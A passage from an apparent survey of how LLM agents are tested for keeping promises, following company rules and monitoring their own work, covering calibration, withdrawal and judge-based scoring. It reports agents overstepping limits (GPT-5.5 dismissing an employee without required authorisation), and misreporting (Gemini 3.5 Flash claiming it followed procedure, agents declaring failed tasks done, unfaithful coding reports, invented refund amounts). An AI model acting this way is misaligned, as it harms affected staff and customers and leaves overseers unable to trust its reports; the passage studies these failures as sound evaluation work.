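It is also doubtful that these announcements were promises. The researchers assigned them so that every model would face the same choices, and told the models that their goal was to maximise their payout. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably also depart from its own. But a model that makes its own announcement could avoid the conflict by announcing what it intends to do.

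The models' explanations also leave it unclear whether they chose to break their word. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind each deviation and found no mention of the announcement in 83% of GPT-5-mini's cases and 26% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Some models may have overlooked the announcement rather than decided to go against it. However, the explanations were brief, and a model may consider something without writing it down.

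### One game or a lasting relationship

Each game lasts a single round, so a player that breaks its word loses no future business. An assistant usually deals with the same people again. Suppose breaking a promise gains g now but ends a relationship that would bring v on each later occasion. If the chance of each further occasion is w, keeping the promise pays when

g < v × w / (1 − w)

With g = €10, v = €3 and w = 0.9, the future is worth €27, so keeping the promise pays more than breaking it. If w drops to 0.5, the future is worth only €3, and breaking the promise pays more. A model that breaks a promise in a single game may therefore keep it with a regular customer, even if it maximizes only its own payout.

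That argument assumes the agent takes the future into account. An agent with no memory of earlier customers, or with instructions to maximise this week's sales, may treat every meeting as the last. One-shot games are also a fair model of some real work, such as bargaining with a stranger on a marketplace. But they are weak evidence of how often assistants with lasting relationships will break promises. Shi and colleagues leave repeated games and self-made announcements to future work.

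A closer test would let the agent make its own promise during ordinary work, such as offering to call a customer back at 16:00, and then give it a more profitable call to make at that time. The tester could vary whether the customer is likely to return. If the agent keeps its promises only to customers who are likely to return, its reliability depends on what it expects to gain.

### Is a consistent story a kept promise?

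Some obligations last for a whole conversation. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces NCP-Bench, in which a model narrates an interactive story based on one of 100 film plots. Another model plays a character who tries to break the plot, for example by demanding to skip to the end. The run stops when a third model finds and confirms a contradiction, or after 100 turns.

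The best of the six models, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a contradiction in 42% of stories, which corresponds to about a 96% chance of avoiding one on each turn. It lasted so long partly because it told stories slowly. It averaged 33 turns but covered only 10% of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 covered 15% in 16 turns. GPT-5.2 now has stronger successors.

The benchmark separates contradictions of fact from broken commitments. A contradiction of fact occurs when, for example, a character walks through a door that the narrator has just described as locked. Depending on the model, 40% to 68% of stories contained such a contradiction. Commitments are rules about the plot, such as that a betrayal must come after an alliance. Models broke these in 24% to 54% of stories.

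Neither kind of error is clearly a broken promise. The narrator never told the player that the door would stay locked, and the plot rules come from the researchers, who hide them from the player. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, recognise commitments to keep something true as well as commitments to bring something about. If a narrator promised a player that no character would come back from the dead, it would be committed to keeping the story consistent on that point. But without a debtor who has taken on the obligation and a creditor who can rely on it, consistency is better described as keeping track of facts and instructions.

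Two further experiments on GPT-4o-mini support treating the two kinds of error separately. With a cooperative player, stories with broken plot rules fell from 26% to 9%, but stories with factual contradictions fell only from 60% to 56%. Pressure from the player therefore seems to explain many broken rules but few contradictions. The other experiment shows that a memory aid can help an agent keep old commitments but make it less responsive to the user. With a memory system called HiAgent, stories with broken rules fell from 26% to 4%, but stories in which the narrator ignored the player's actions rose from 13% to 38%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the system's summaries lost the details of what the player had done.

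### Rules that the agent never promised to follow

An agent is bound by its employer's rules even if it never promised to follow them. The rules already apply when it starts work, and a customer or colleague usually can't release it from them. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow such rules in 65 office tasks at fictional companies. Each task has its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and the request may be as simple as dealing with the day's emails.

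Programs check the final state of the files, messages and calendars against an average of about 13 criteria per task. Some criteria require an action and others forbid one, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. In one task, the agent has to add three exit interviews to a calendar with 283 events, and it fails unless the calendar ends with exactly 286 events.

Claude Fable 5 with maximum reasoning passed 36.2% of runs, the highest rate among 30 configurations in July 2026. The best model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may do much better. Many runs narrowly missed the strict pass mark. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one failed criterion, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9% to about 46%.

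Forgetting explains only some of the failures. One handbook allowed dismissals only with written authorisation from either of two named people. A vice-president who was neither of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for the authorisation, found none and dismissed the employee anyway. It had not forgotten the rule and was able to follow it, but it followed the most recent request instead.

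An agent can break a promise in the same way, when a new request arrives at 14:00 along with the data. But HANDBOOK.md scores can't replace a test of promises. An agent could follow every written rule and still forget what it told a customer, because no handbook contains that promise.

Agents' reports about their own work were also unreliable. In a pharmacy task, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a request based on a lab result that was one day too old, without opening the result, and then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. A tester should therefore check the manager's inbox for the sales report. False reports also do harm. As *Governing Governance* (2017) notes, a promise gives the creditor an expectation, and a manager who believes the sales report is on its way won't look for another source.

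Promises can also conflict with rules. Suppose an agent promises a customer a refund by Friday, then finds that the handbook requires a supervisor's approval for refunds of that size. The agent has no authority to drop the promise or ignore the rule. It should ask the supervisor straight away and tell the customer that the refund may be late or may not come. The test should fail an agent that pays without approval, or one that follows the rule but leaves the customer expecting the money by Friday.

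## Testing whether an agent monitors its own performance

In the pharmacy task, Gemini 3.5 Flash reported that it had followed the procedure strictly, although it had never opened the lab result it relied on. It may not have noticed the omission, or it may have noticed and carried on. To find out which, a tester has to measure what an agent notices about its own work separately from what it does in response.

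### Monitoring and control

The usual starting point is a theory of human memory from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which divides thinking into two levels. The object level does the task, such as learning a list of words, and the meta-level keeps a model of how the task is going. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level, and control acts back down on the object level to start, continue or stop an action. Control brings back no information itself, so it needs monitoring to guide it.

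Poor monitoring can lead to poor control. In one experiment, people studied each item until they were sure they would remember it in a test, but then recalled only 49% of the items. They used their own judgement to decide when to stop studying, and it was far too optimistic.

For an agent, the theory suggests four things to test, which the Copenhagen booking task can illustrate.

| Ability | Example | What the tester compares |
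|---|---|---|
| Confidence before acting | The agent gives itself an 80% chance of finding a trip for €800 | Its estimates and its success rate |
| Tracking progress | It reports that it has booked the flight but not the room | Its report and the booking records |
| Detecting errors | It notices that the ticket is for the wrong weekend | The errors it notices and the errors present |
| Changing its behaviour | It corrects the date before it pays | Its actions with and without an error |

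An agent that scores well on one of these will not necessarily score well on another. Even in people, predictions of how hard something will be to learn correlate only modestly with later judgements of how well they have learned it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that an agent is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

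To measure calibration, testers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines it for agents as the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

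An agent can be well calibrated without its confidence distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. For example, suppose two agents each get 70 of 100 answers right. One reports 70% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence never varies. The other reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.95 ≈ 0.29.

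The overconfident agent is more useful once a tester has seen its results, because the tester can then treat "95%" as a warning. The other agent always reports 70%, which can't help the tester tell likely successes from likely failures. Yet the constant agent has the better Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better), with 0.21 against 0.27. Testers should therefore report calibration and discrimination separately.

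In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for their confidence before and after answering 100 reasoning problems. These are the results for seven of the models, based on the confidence they gave after answering.

| Model | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
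| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

GPT-OSS was the best of these models at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its stated confidence was off by about 41 percentage points on average. With only 100 problems, small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Stronger models have appeared since, including successors to the Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash.

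### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

A tester can make the model decide what to do with its answer instead of asking for a number. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions in six areas: learning, metacognitive calibration, social cognition, attention, executive functions and prospective regulation (deciding in advance whether to seek help). One question asks whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. After answering, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw its answer, and whether to bet that it is right.

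The main measure is

withdrawal difference = (share of wrong answers withdrawn) − (share of right answers withdrawn)

Suppose an agent gives 200 answers, of which 60 are wrong, and withdraws 24 of the wrong answers and 14 of the right ones. It has withdrawn 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a difference of 30 points. Of the 162 answers it keeps, 126 are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 78%. As with the commitment score, an agent that treats every case alike scores 0.

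The table gives each model's average difference over the first five areas. The accuracy ranks cover 19 models.

| Model | Accuracy rank | Withdrawal difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 31.6 |
| Qwen Coder 480B | 10 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 12 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen 235B | 11 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14 | 23.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 21.0 |
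| GLM-5 | 1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 |

Cacioli describes three patterns. Eight models withdrew wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones. Five, including four Gemini models, kept nearly everything. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although almost all its scored answers were right, and Cacioli left the model out of the rankings. Moving the cut-offs for these patterns by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models. Newer models have overtaken the strongest ones tested.

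The correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal difference was 0.16, which suggests that the two are nearly unrelated, although Cacioli also concludes that the rankings for accuracy and monitoring are largely inverted. A buyer therefore can't infer one from the other, and has no reason to expect the most accurate model to monitor itself badly.

Some of the scores depend on very few mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 had a difference of 93 points on executive functions, but it got only two of those 88 questions wrong (97.7% accuracy). Without that area, its average would fall from 39.4 to 26 points. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on executive functions, so it had no wrong answers to withdraw. The comparison would be fairer if each model got questions hard enough to produce a similar number of errors.

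The withdrawal difference also depends on how willing an agent is to withdraw answers. Suppose the agent that withdrew 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones becomes more reluctant, and withdraws only 2% of its right answers. Under the standard bell-curve model, it would then withdraw about 15% of its wrong ones. The difference would fall from 30 to 13 points, even though the agent could tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) warn that such biases distort many simple measures of the link between confidence and accuracy, and review alternatives that allow for them.

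*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* shows this problem in real models from 2025 or earlier. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. Grok-3's choices reflected some knowledge of which questions it could answer, but it delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 delegated too rarely. No model scored above 0.32 on a scale where 0 means no relationship between delegating and being wrong and 1 means a perfect one.

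The prospective questions in Cacioli's battery test whether a model seeks help before answering. A right answer earns full credit, a right answer with a hint earns half, and declining earns a quarter. If a hint guarantees a right answer, a model should ask for one when its own chance of being right is below 50%. Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of these questions without help, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulation. But Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so a hint would have helped on few questions. Gemini 3 Flash also almost never asked for help and earned 94%.

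### Signals that do not change behaviour

In Cao and colleagues' study, models' confidence generally predicted whether they were right, but it did not consistently affect how long they reasoned. Claude models often reasoned for less time when they were confident, whereas several open models reasoned for longer. No model consistently put extra work into the problems it was least certain about. This is only indirect evidence that models control their effort poorly, because a confident model may still need a long calculation, and extra effort is wasted on a problem the model cannot solve.

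Cao and colleagues then built a harness that acts on the model's confidence. A small classifier, trained on the model's earlier results, either accepts an answer or triggers another attempt. Each new attempt includes the earlier answers and the model's stated doubts about them, but not the earlier reasoning. If there are several attempts, the harness calls the model again to choose one.

The harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on 1,859 questions from 48.3% to 56.9%, and raised the average cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every question and choosing among them gave 53.7% accuracy and cost $1.42 per question. Most of the harness's gain came from questions on which the model had low confidence, where accuracy rose from 16% to 42%. On the model's most confident answers, accuracy fell from 67% to 64%.

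It is less clear how much the confidence itself contributed. In a test on 100 questions, the harness scored 47.0%, while retrying questions at random with the same average number of attempts scored 45.7%. With so few questions, that gap is far too small to show a real difference. The larger comparison is more convincing, but there the harness also gave each retry the doubts from earlier attempts, which the four separate attempts did not have.

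*MetaLoop* (Petrova, Burden and Wynne) tested 12 models and 460 people on seven tasks covering uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. Most models produced useful confidence estimates but didn't act on them appropriately. Only one model was both well calibrated and rational in its betting. People also struggled to act on their confidence, but because they feared losses too much, whereas the models were overconfident. People were clearly better than the models at noticing when a question needed clarification. The published summary does not name the models or give their scores.

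Overconfidence can make a monitoring problem look like a control problem. Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of 0.53 in Cao and colleagues' test and kept at least 95% of its answers in Cacioli's. A model that assigns high confidence to nearly all its answers may be acting consistently with that confidence when it withdraws few of them.

A tester can separate failures of monitoring from failures of control by asking for a confidence estimate and then offering a bet at stated stakes. If a right answer wins €1 and a wrong one loses €3, betting is worthwhile only when the model has a better than 75% chance of being right. A model that reports 60% and bets has failed at control, while one that reports 95% and bets, but is right only half the time in such cases, has failed at monitoring. Cacioli asked models to keep or withdraw answers without specifying the penalty for a mistake, so those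 questions cannot separate the two failures.

### When stated actions and driving actions disagree

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş et al., 2026) compares how models say a car should drive with the path they plan for it. The researchers collected 1,000 recordings of unusual road situations, such as accidents, roadworks and bad weather, for the KITScenes LongTail dataset. Each of ten models explained how the car should steer and accelerate, then produced a path. A program compared four steering and acceleration actions in the explanation with those in the path. Where they disagreed, the researchers converted the stated actions into a second path and scored both paths.

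| Model | Scenarios with full agreement | Average agreement per action | Disagreements in which the stated actions did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3% | 67% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9% | 73% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4% | 71% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7% | 61% | 85.1% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 56% | 37.9% |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7% | 50% | 79.8% |

The explanation and the path therefore disagreed somewhere in 50% to 97% of scenarios. These rates are high partly because the rule is strict and counts one mismatch in four actions as a disagreement. GPT-5.6 Luna matched 73% of the individual actions. The three general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, are weaker than the best current models.

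For eight of the ten models, following the stated actions gave better paths on average. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models reason adequately but are bad at turning their reasoning into a path. The exceptions were two versions of Alpamayo, a model built for driving, which produced the best paths of the ten and were usually right to depart from their explanations.

The mismatch between a model's explanation and its path may not be the same gap between knowing and doing, because the explanation may not have been a plan. When the researchers removed the reasoning from four driving models, their paths hardly changed. In OneVL, one of the four, the written reasoning is not connected to the part that produces the path. General-purpose models may also be bad at writing a path as a list of coordinates. No car followed these paths, so the models had no chance to see an action go wrong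 and correct it. To test monitoring, a researcher could draw the path on the camera image, ask the model whether it matches the explanation, and let the model revise it.

### How a car represents its own abilities

Engineers of automated cars can build an explicit model of what the car can do, so they don't have to rely on written explanations. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) calls this model a self-representation. It includes the car's shape, how the car moves, how its parts depend on one another, and how well each of its abilities is working. Self-perception is the process of updating this information from sensor data.

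An agent can use a skill graph to record how well each of its abilities is working. The graph connects each ability to the others it depends on and gives each a quality value. For instance, a car's ability to change lanes depends on detecting vehicles behind it, which depends on the rear sensors. If mud covers those sensors, the car's software should lower the value for changing lanes but not for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The car can then continue with fewer options instead of switching itself off.

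At each moment, the car may choose only from

allowed actions = (actions that are safe in the surroundings) ∩ (actions the car can currently perform)

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot see behind itself and wants to drive straight across a junction. The fault has little effect on this plan because the car can still see all the roads that meet there. The fault would matter more if the car wanted to change lanes. Crossing the same junction could be dangerous for a car that cannot see to its left, because traffic may come from that side.

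The range of conditions in which a self-driving car can operate safely may shrink during a journey. Engineers call the remaining conditions a restricted operational domain. To test whether the car adapts to this restriction, a tester can disable one sensor at a time and check which maneuvers the car stops attempting. It should give up every maneuver that needs the disabled sensor and keep the rest.

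The same test works for an agent's tools. If the payment tool fails, a booking agent can still compare prices but should not promise to buy a ticket.

### Confidence during long tasks

Cacioli gave the models each question separately, and Cao and colleagues leave tests on agents to future work. Tests like theirs can show that a model's confidence carries some information about its answers. But in a long task, later actions can fix or undo earlier work, and much of the evidence is in files or on web pages that the agent has to open.

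In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of success at several points in 100 coding tasks. These are the average estimates, in per cent.

| Model | Actual success | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 |
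| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 |

Claude's calibration error fell from 0.31 at the first checkpoint to 0.21 at the last because its estimates moved closer to its low success rate. But its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52, so by the last checkpoint its estimates hardly distinguished successes from failures. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but its estimates remained far too high. All three models now have stronger successors.

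Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their confidence after the run. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so the instruction made it more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell further for bad repairs, but the difference was too small to be conclusive with 100 tasks.

A separate agent running on the same model made the estimates. It could read the files but not change them. The study therefore tests whether a model can judge an agent like itself, which is not quite the same as an agent noticing its own mistakes while it works.

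Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked the working agent itself for its confidence at every step. They tested Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 on difficult research questions. Confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, neither confidence nor any other signal they tested exceeded 0.60. They attribute the low halfway scores largely to agents changing their search direction, which happened 8.5 times per run on one benchmark.

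An agent can monitor itself well even if its confidence halfway through a task is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed. In one published run, an agent looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador lowered its confidence from 70% to 55% over four searches as it changed its approach, then raised it to 95% when it found the right man. Its doubts about the early searches were reasonable, but a test that treats low confidence as a prediction of failure would count them as errors. A better test would be to ask the agent how likely its current approach is to work, and then check whether it changes approach when that estimate is low.

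A high AUROC during a run can also be misleading. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) gives three reasons why confidence may predict success: the task is easy, the run is nearly over, or this attempt is going well. Only the last shows that an agent is following its own progress. After Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict its own success in the household simulation ALFWorld, the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68, but a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79.

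Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step, rules out the first two explanations. The trained agent did less well on this comparison. From its first step it could identify tasks it would probably fail, but it had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Testers who report a single figure for confidence during a run should therefore also report what the step number alone would predict.

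### Planting errors that an agent must find

All of these studies require a confidence estimate, and the request for one may itself prompt a model to reflect. To test unprompted monitoring, a tester can plant an error and see whether the agent notices it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) does this with web agents. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return a purchase, and the test software sent back a false success message. The agent declared the task finished without checking the status of the order.

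Four of the six agents that worked from text declared nearly every disrupted run complete, and 54% to 85% of the runs they declared complete had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 declared only about 65% of their runs complete, but 58% and 55% of those had failed. Sonnet 4.6 had the best withdrawal difference in Cacioli's battery, so its restraint may carry over from short questions to long tasks, but most of its declarations of success were still wrong. This is evidence from only one model, and the disruptions made the tasks unusually hard, but it is a good reason not to replace a test like this with a question-answering score.

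Agents can also fail to notice that they have succeeded. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested models that control a simulated body and must report when they reach a goal. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs. In 201 of those, it never reported success and mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only four runs. A benchmark that records only the success rate would not distinguish such runs from those in which the agent never reached the goal.

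Even an agent that checks its work may check the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose code passed 225 tests. The agent uploaded its changes and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded them to a different place from the one where the requested change was waiting for review. The tests were evidence that the code worked, but not that the agent had delivered it to the right place.

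A tester can find out where monitoring breaks down by recording whether the agent checks its work, notices the error and responds to it. Suppose a booking site falsely confirms a flight in 100 runs. The agent opens its list of reservations in 60 runs, notices that the flight is missing in 54 of those (90%), and either books it again or tells the customer in 45 of those (83%). Its main weakness is that it often doesn't check, which a tester couldn't learn from the overall success rate of 45%.

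*Bounded Loops* (2026) recommends using a check that the agent cannot alter to decide whether a task is complete. This is sensible for a working product, but a test of the agent's own monitoring has to run without that check. The test also needs runs with a genuine confirmation, because an agent that distrusts every confirmation could buy the same ticket twice.

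## How runs are scored and whether the categories hold up

In the test with false booking confirmations, a tester has to determine whether the agent checked its reservations, noticed the missing flight and did something about it. The answer is in the trajectory, which may be hundreds of steps long. A program, a person or another model has to read the trajectory and label it.

### Programs, people and models as judges

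A program can read the booking records and check that the agent spent no more than €800. This check costs almost nothing and gives the same answer every time. Programs are worse at judging how an agent worked, because comparing its steps with a fixed list fails any agent that finds another valid approach. People can recognise such approaches, but they are slow and often disagree, as Oota and colleagues found.

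Language-model judges are faster, but they tend to overestimate success and miss details in long runs, according to earlier work cited by Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* The researchers therefore divided the work among several judges, each with its own question about the agent's goal, plan or actions (hence "GPA"). They tested these judges on 59 runs of a research agent in which experts had labelled 281 errors.

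| Judge | Question | Labelled errors of this type | Share found | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | Is the plan a good way to reach the goal? | 14 | 71% | 70% |
| Plan adherence | Did the agent follow its plan, including any revisions? | 65 | 89% | 86% |
| Tool selection | Did it choose the best tool for each step? | 104 | 97% | 87% |
| Tool calling | Did it use each tool correctly and read the result correctly? | 128 | 97% | 73% |
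| Logical consistency | Does each step follow from what came before? | 140 | 83% | 88% |
| Execution efficiency | Did it avoid wasted steps? | 119 | 93% | 36% |

The separate judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which has had several successors. Together they found 95% of the errors and identified the right step for 86%. A single judge asked to find every kind of error found at most 55% and identified the right step for at most 49%. The gap was wider for minor errors. The separate judges found 81% of these, and the single judge found at most 30%.

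The judges' agreement with human scores, on a three-level scale, averaged 73%. The efficiency judge agreed least with humans, even though it was the most consistent, giving nearly the same score each time it read the same run. Consistent scores therefore don't show that a judge is accurate. Jia and colleagues suspect that the efficiency judge marked runs down for errors unrelated to efficiency.

The 95% figure also depends on how strict the standard is for counting an error as found. Human reviewers credited the tool-calling judge with finding 97% of the errors it was meant to catch, but a stricter automated grader credited it with 79%.

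The plan-adherence judge comes closest to measuring commitment to a plan. It found 58 of the 65 errors that people labelled as plan-adherence errors, but its precision was only 52%, so it must have flagged about 111 errors. Jia and colleagues attribute low precision partly to real errors that the experts missed. However, the published accuracy figures are consistent only if all 111 are among the 281 labelled errors. The other 53 would then be real errors that people put in other categories. In that case, the judge was better at detecting errors than at classifying them, and the figures don't show how often it flags a correct step.

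This judge accepts revised plans, unlike Oota and colleagues' program, and the plan-quality judge checks whether a revision deals with what prompted it. Replacing a badly delayed flight could therefore pass. But the judges need a visible plan, so Jia and colleagues could not use them on two other agents that did not record one.

### Successes that break the rules

A judge can also look for violations in runs that a benchmark counts as successes. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, did this for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. A success stayed a success only if the run also passed six checks:

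- The agent's actions followed the company's policy.
- It described the policy correctly.
- It did what it said it had done or would do.
- It reported prices, dates and other data correctly.
- It respected the customer's wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

Each model attempted every task four times. The last two columns give the share of tasks the model passed in all four attempts. All figures are percentages.

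| Model and domain | Success rate | Success without violations | Successes with a violation | All four passed | All four passed without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79 | 58 | 27 | 58 | 24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 27 | 44 | 18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61 | 27 | 56 | 31 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48 | 30 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68 | 16 | 76 | 46 | 3 |
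| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40 | 9 | 78 | 18 | 2 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes therefore involved a violation. The checks also changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral had more successes than Kimi but fewer without violations. Mistral often invented or miscalculated details such as refund amounts, while Kimi's violations mostly concerned policy. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

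GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own. With six checks, a judge that wrongly failed each one 5% of the time would reject 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26% of flawless successes. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and confirmed about 94% to 95% of those rejections. They report no similar review of the successes it accepted, so there may be more violations than the table shows.

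The rule is also severe. Misstating a baggage allowance disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does, though a company would care far more about the refund. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk. Meanwhile, testers could publish the rate of each kind of violation so that readers can apply their own weights.

Some runs succeeded only because of how the benchmark worked. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the run stopped before the agent could act.

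### Six decisions and nine kinds of failure

The six checks show whether an agent broke a rule, but not whether it should have stopped to ask a question first. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) proposes labelling the decision an agent faces at each point as one of six types.

| Decision | When it is right | Example from the booking task |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The task is clear, authorised and safe | The customer has chosen a flight and approved the purchase |
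| Ask | Without more information, the agent would probably do the wrong thing | "Next weekend" could mean either of two weekends |
| Refuse | The request is harmful or exceeds the agent's authority | The customer wants to pay with a stranger's card |
| Stop | The task is complete or impossible, or more steps would be useless or unsafe | The flight and room are both booked |
| Confirm | The action is sensitive or irreversible | The ticket is non-refundable |
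| Recover | Something has gone wrong and needs repair | The reservation has the wrong date |

These labels make metacognitive control easier to score. An agent that asks about everything and one that never asks can have the same overall accuracy, but they make opposite mistakes.

For whole trajectories, Mazaheri and Mazaheri adopt nine failure types from AgentRx, a Microsoft framework for finding faults in agents. The types are misunderstanding the goal, choosing the wrong tool, giving a tool the wrong input, misreading a result, breaking a constraint, failing to recover, continuing too long, trusting malicious content, and relying on outdated or corrupted memory. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also label the source of each error and its impact separately. For instance, entering the wrong date counts as giving a tool the wrong input whether the customer ends up with a useless ticket or only pays a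 fee to change it.

None of the nine types covers bad plans, abandoned plans or broken promises. The agent that bought its flight before checking room prices used suitable tools correctly and, by luck, stayed within the budget, so a labeller using this list would probably call its run valid.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri also audited 15 agent benchmarks. For each aspect of behaviour, they gave a benchmark 2 if it measured that aspect directly, 1 if its tasks involved the aspect without measuring it directly, and 0 otherwise.

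| Aspect | Benchmarks that measure it directly |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 9 |
| Security | 4 |
| Diagnosis of trajectories | 3 |
| Control decisions | 2 |
| Memory | 1 |
| Efficiency | 0 |

No benchmark directly measured both control decisions and the causes of failure. The exact counts are less certain, because the scores are the authors' own judgements and the paper's text and table each list a different set of 15 benchmarks, with only 12 in common.

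### What happens without a list of categories

Mazaheri and Mazaheri then gave eight models short descriptions of agents at work. In 684 cases, the model had to say what the agent should do next, and in 400 it had to diagnose what had gone wrong, if anything. One version of the prompt listed the categories. The other asked the model to answer in its own words. A program then matched each of these answers to a category by keyword, with help from Claude Haiku 4.5 when no keyword fitted. These are the percentages of answers that matched the key.

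| Model | Decision, with list | Decision, without | Diagnosis, with list | Diagnosis, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95 | 88 | 95 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 91 | 90 | 82 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 89 | 84 | 93 | 56 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89 | 78 | 90 | 56 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87 | 79 | 94 | 54 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 86 | 82 | 91 | 54 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74 | 72 | 69 | 54 |

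Diagnosis scores fell by 15 to 40 percentage points without the list. GPT-5.4 mini moved from seventh place to first, though its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far too small to be meaningful. Decision scores fell by only 1 to 11 points, probably because that prompt still offered six types of action, such as "user question" and "confirmation request", which closely match the six decisions.

A diagnosis that differs from the answer key may still be right. If an agent buys a flight that breaks the budget, one reader may say that it ignored the limit and another that it chose the wrong flight, but only one of these answers counts as correct. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the cases and their answers, and nobody checked a sample against human judgement. The results are therefore better evidence that a list of categories can raise scores than of how well any of the eight models diagnoses failures. All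 eight are weaker than the best current models.

The models also judged only descriptions. A model that selects "confirm" from a list might still buy the non-refundable ticket when it does the booking itself. Testers should at least run the same cases with and without the list, as with written plans.

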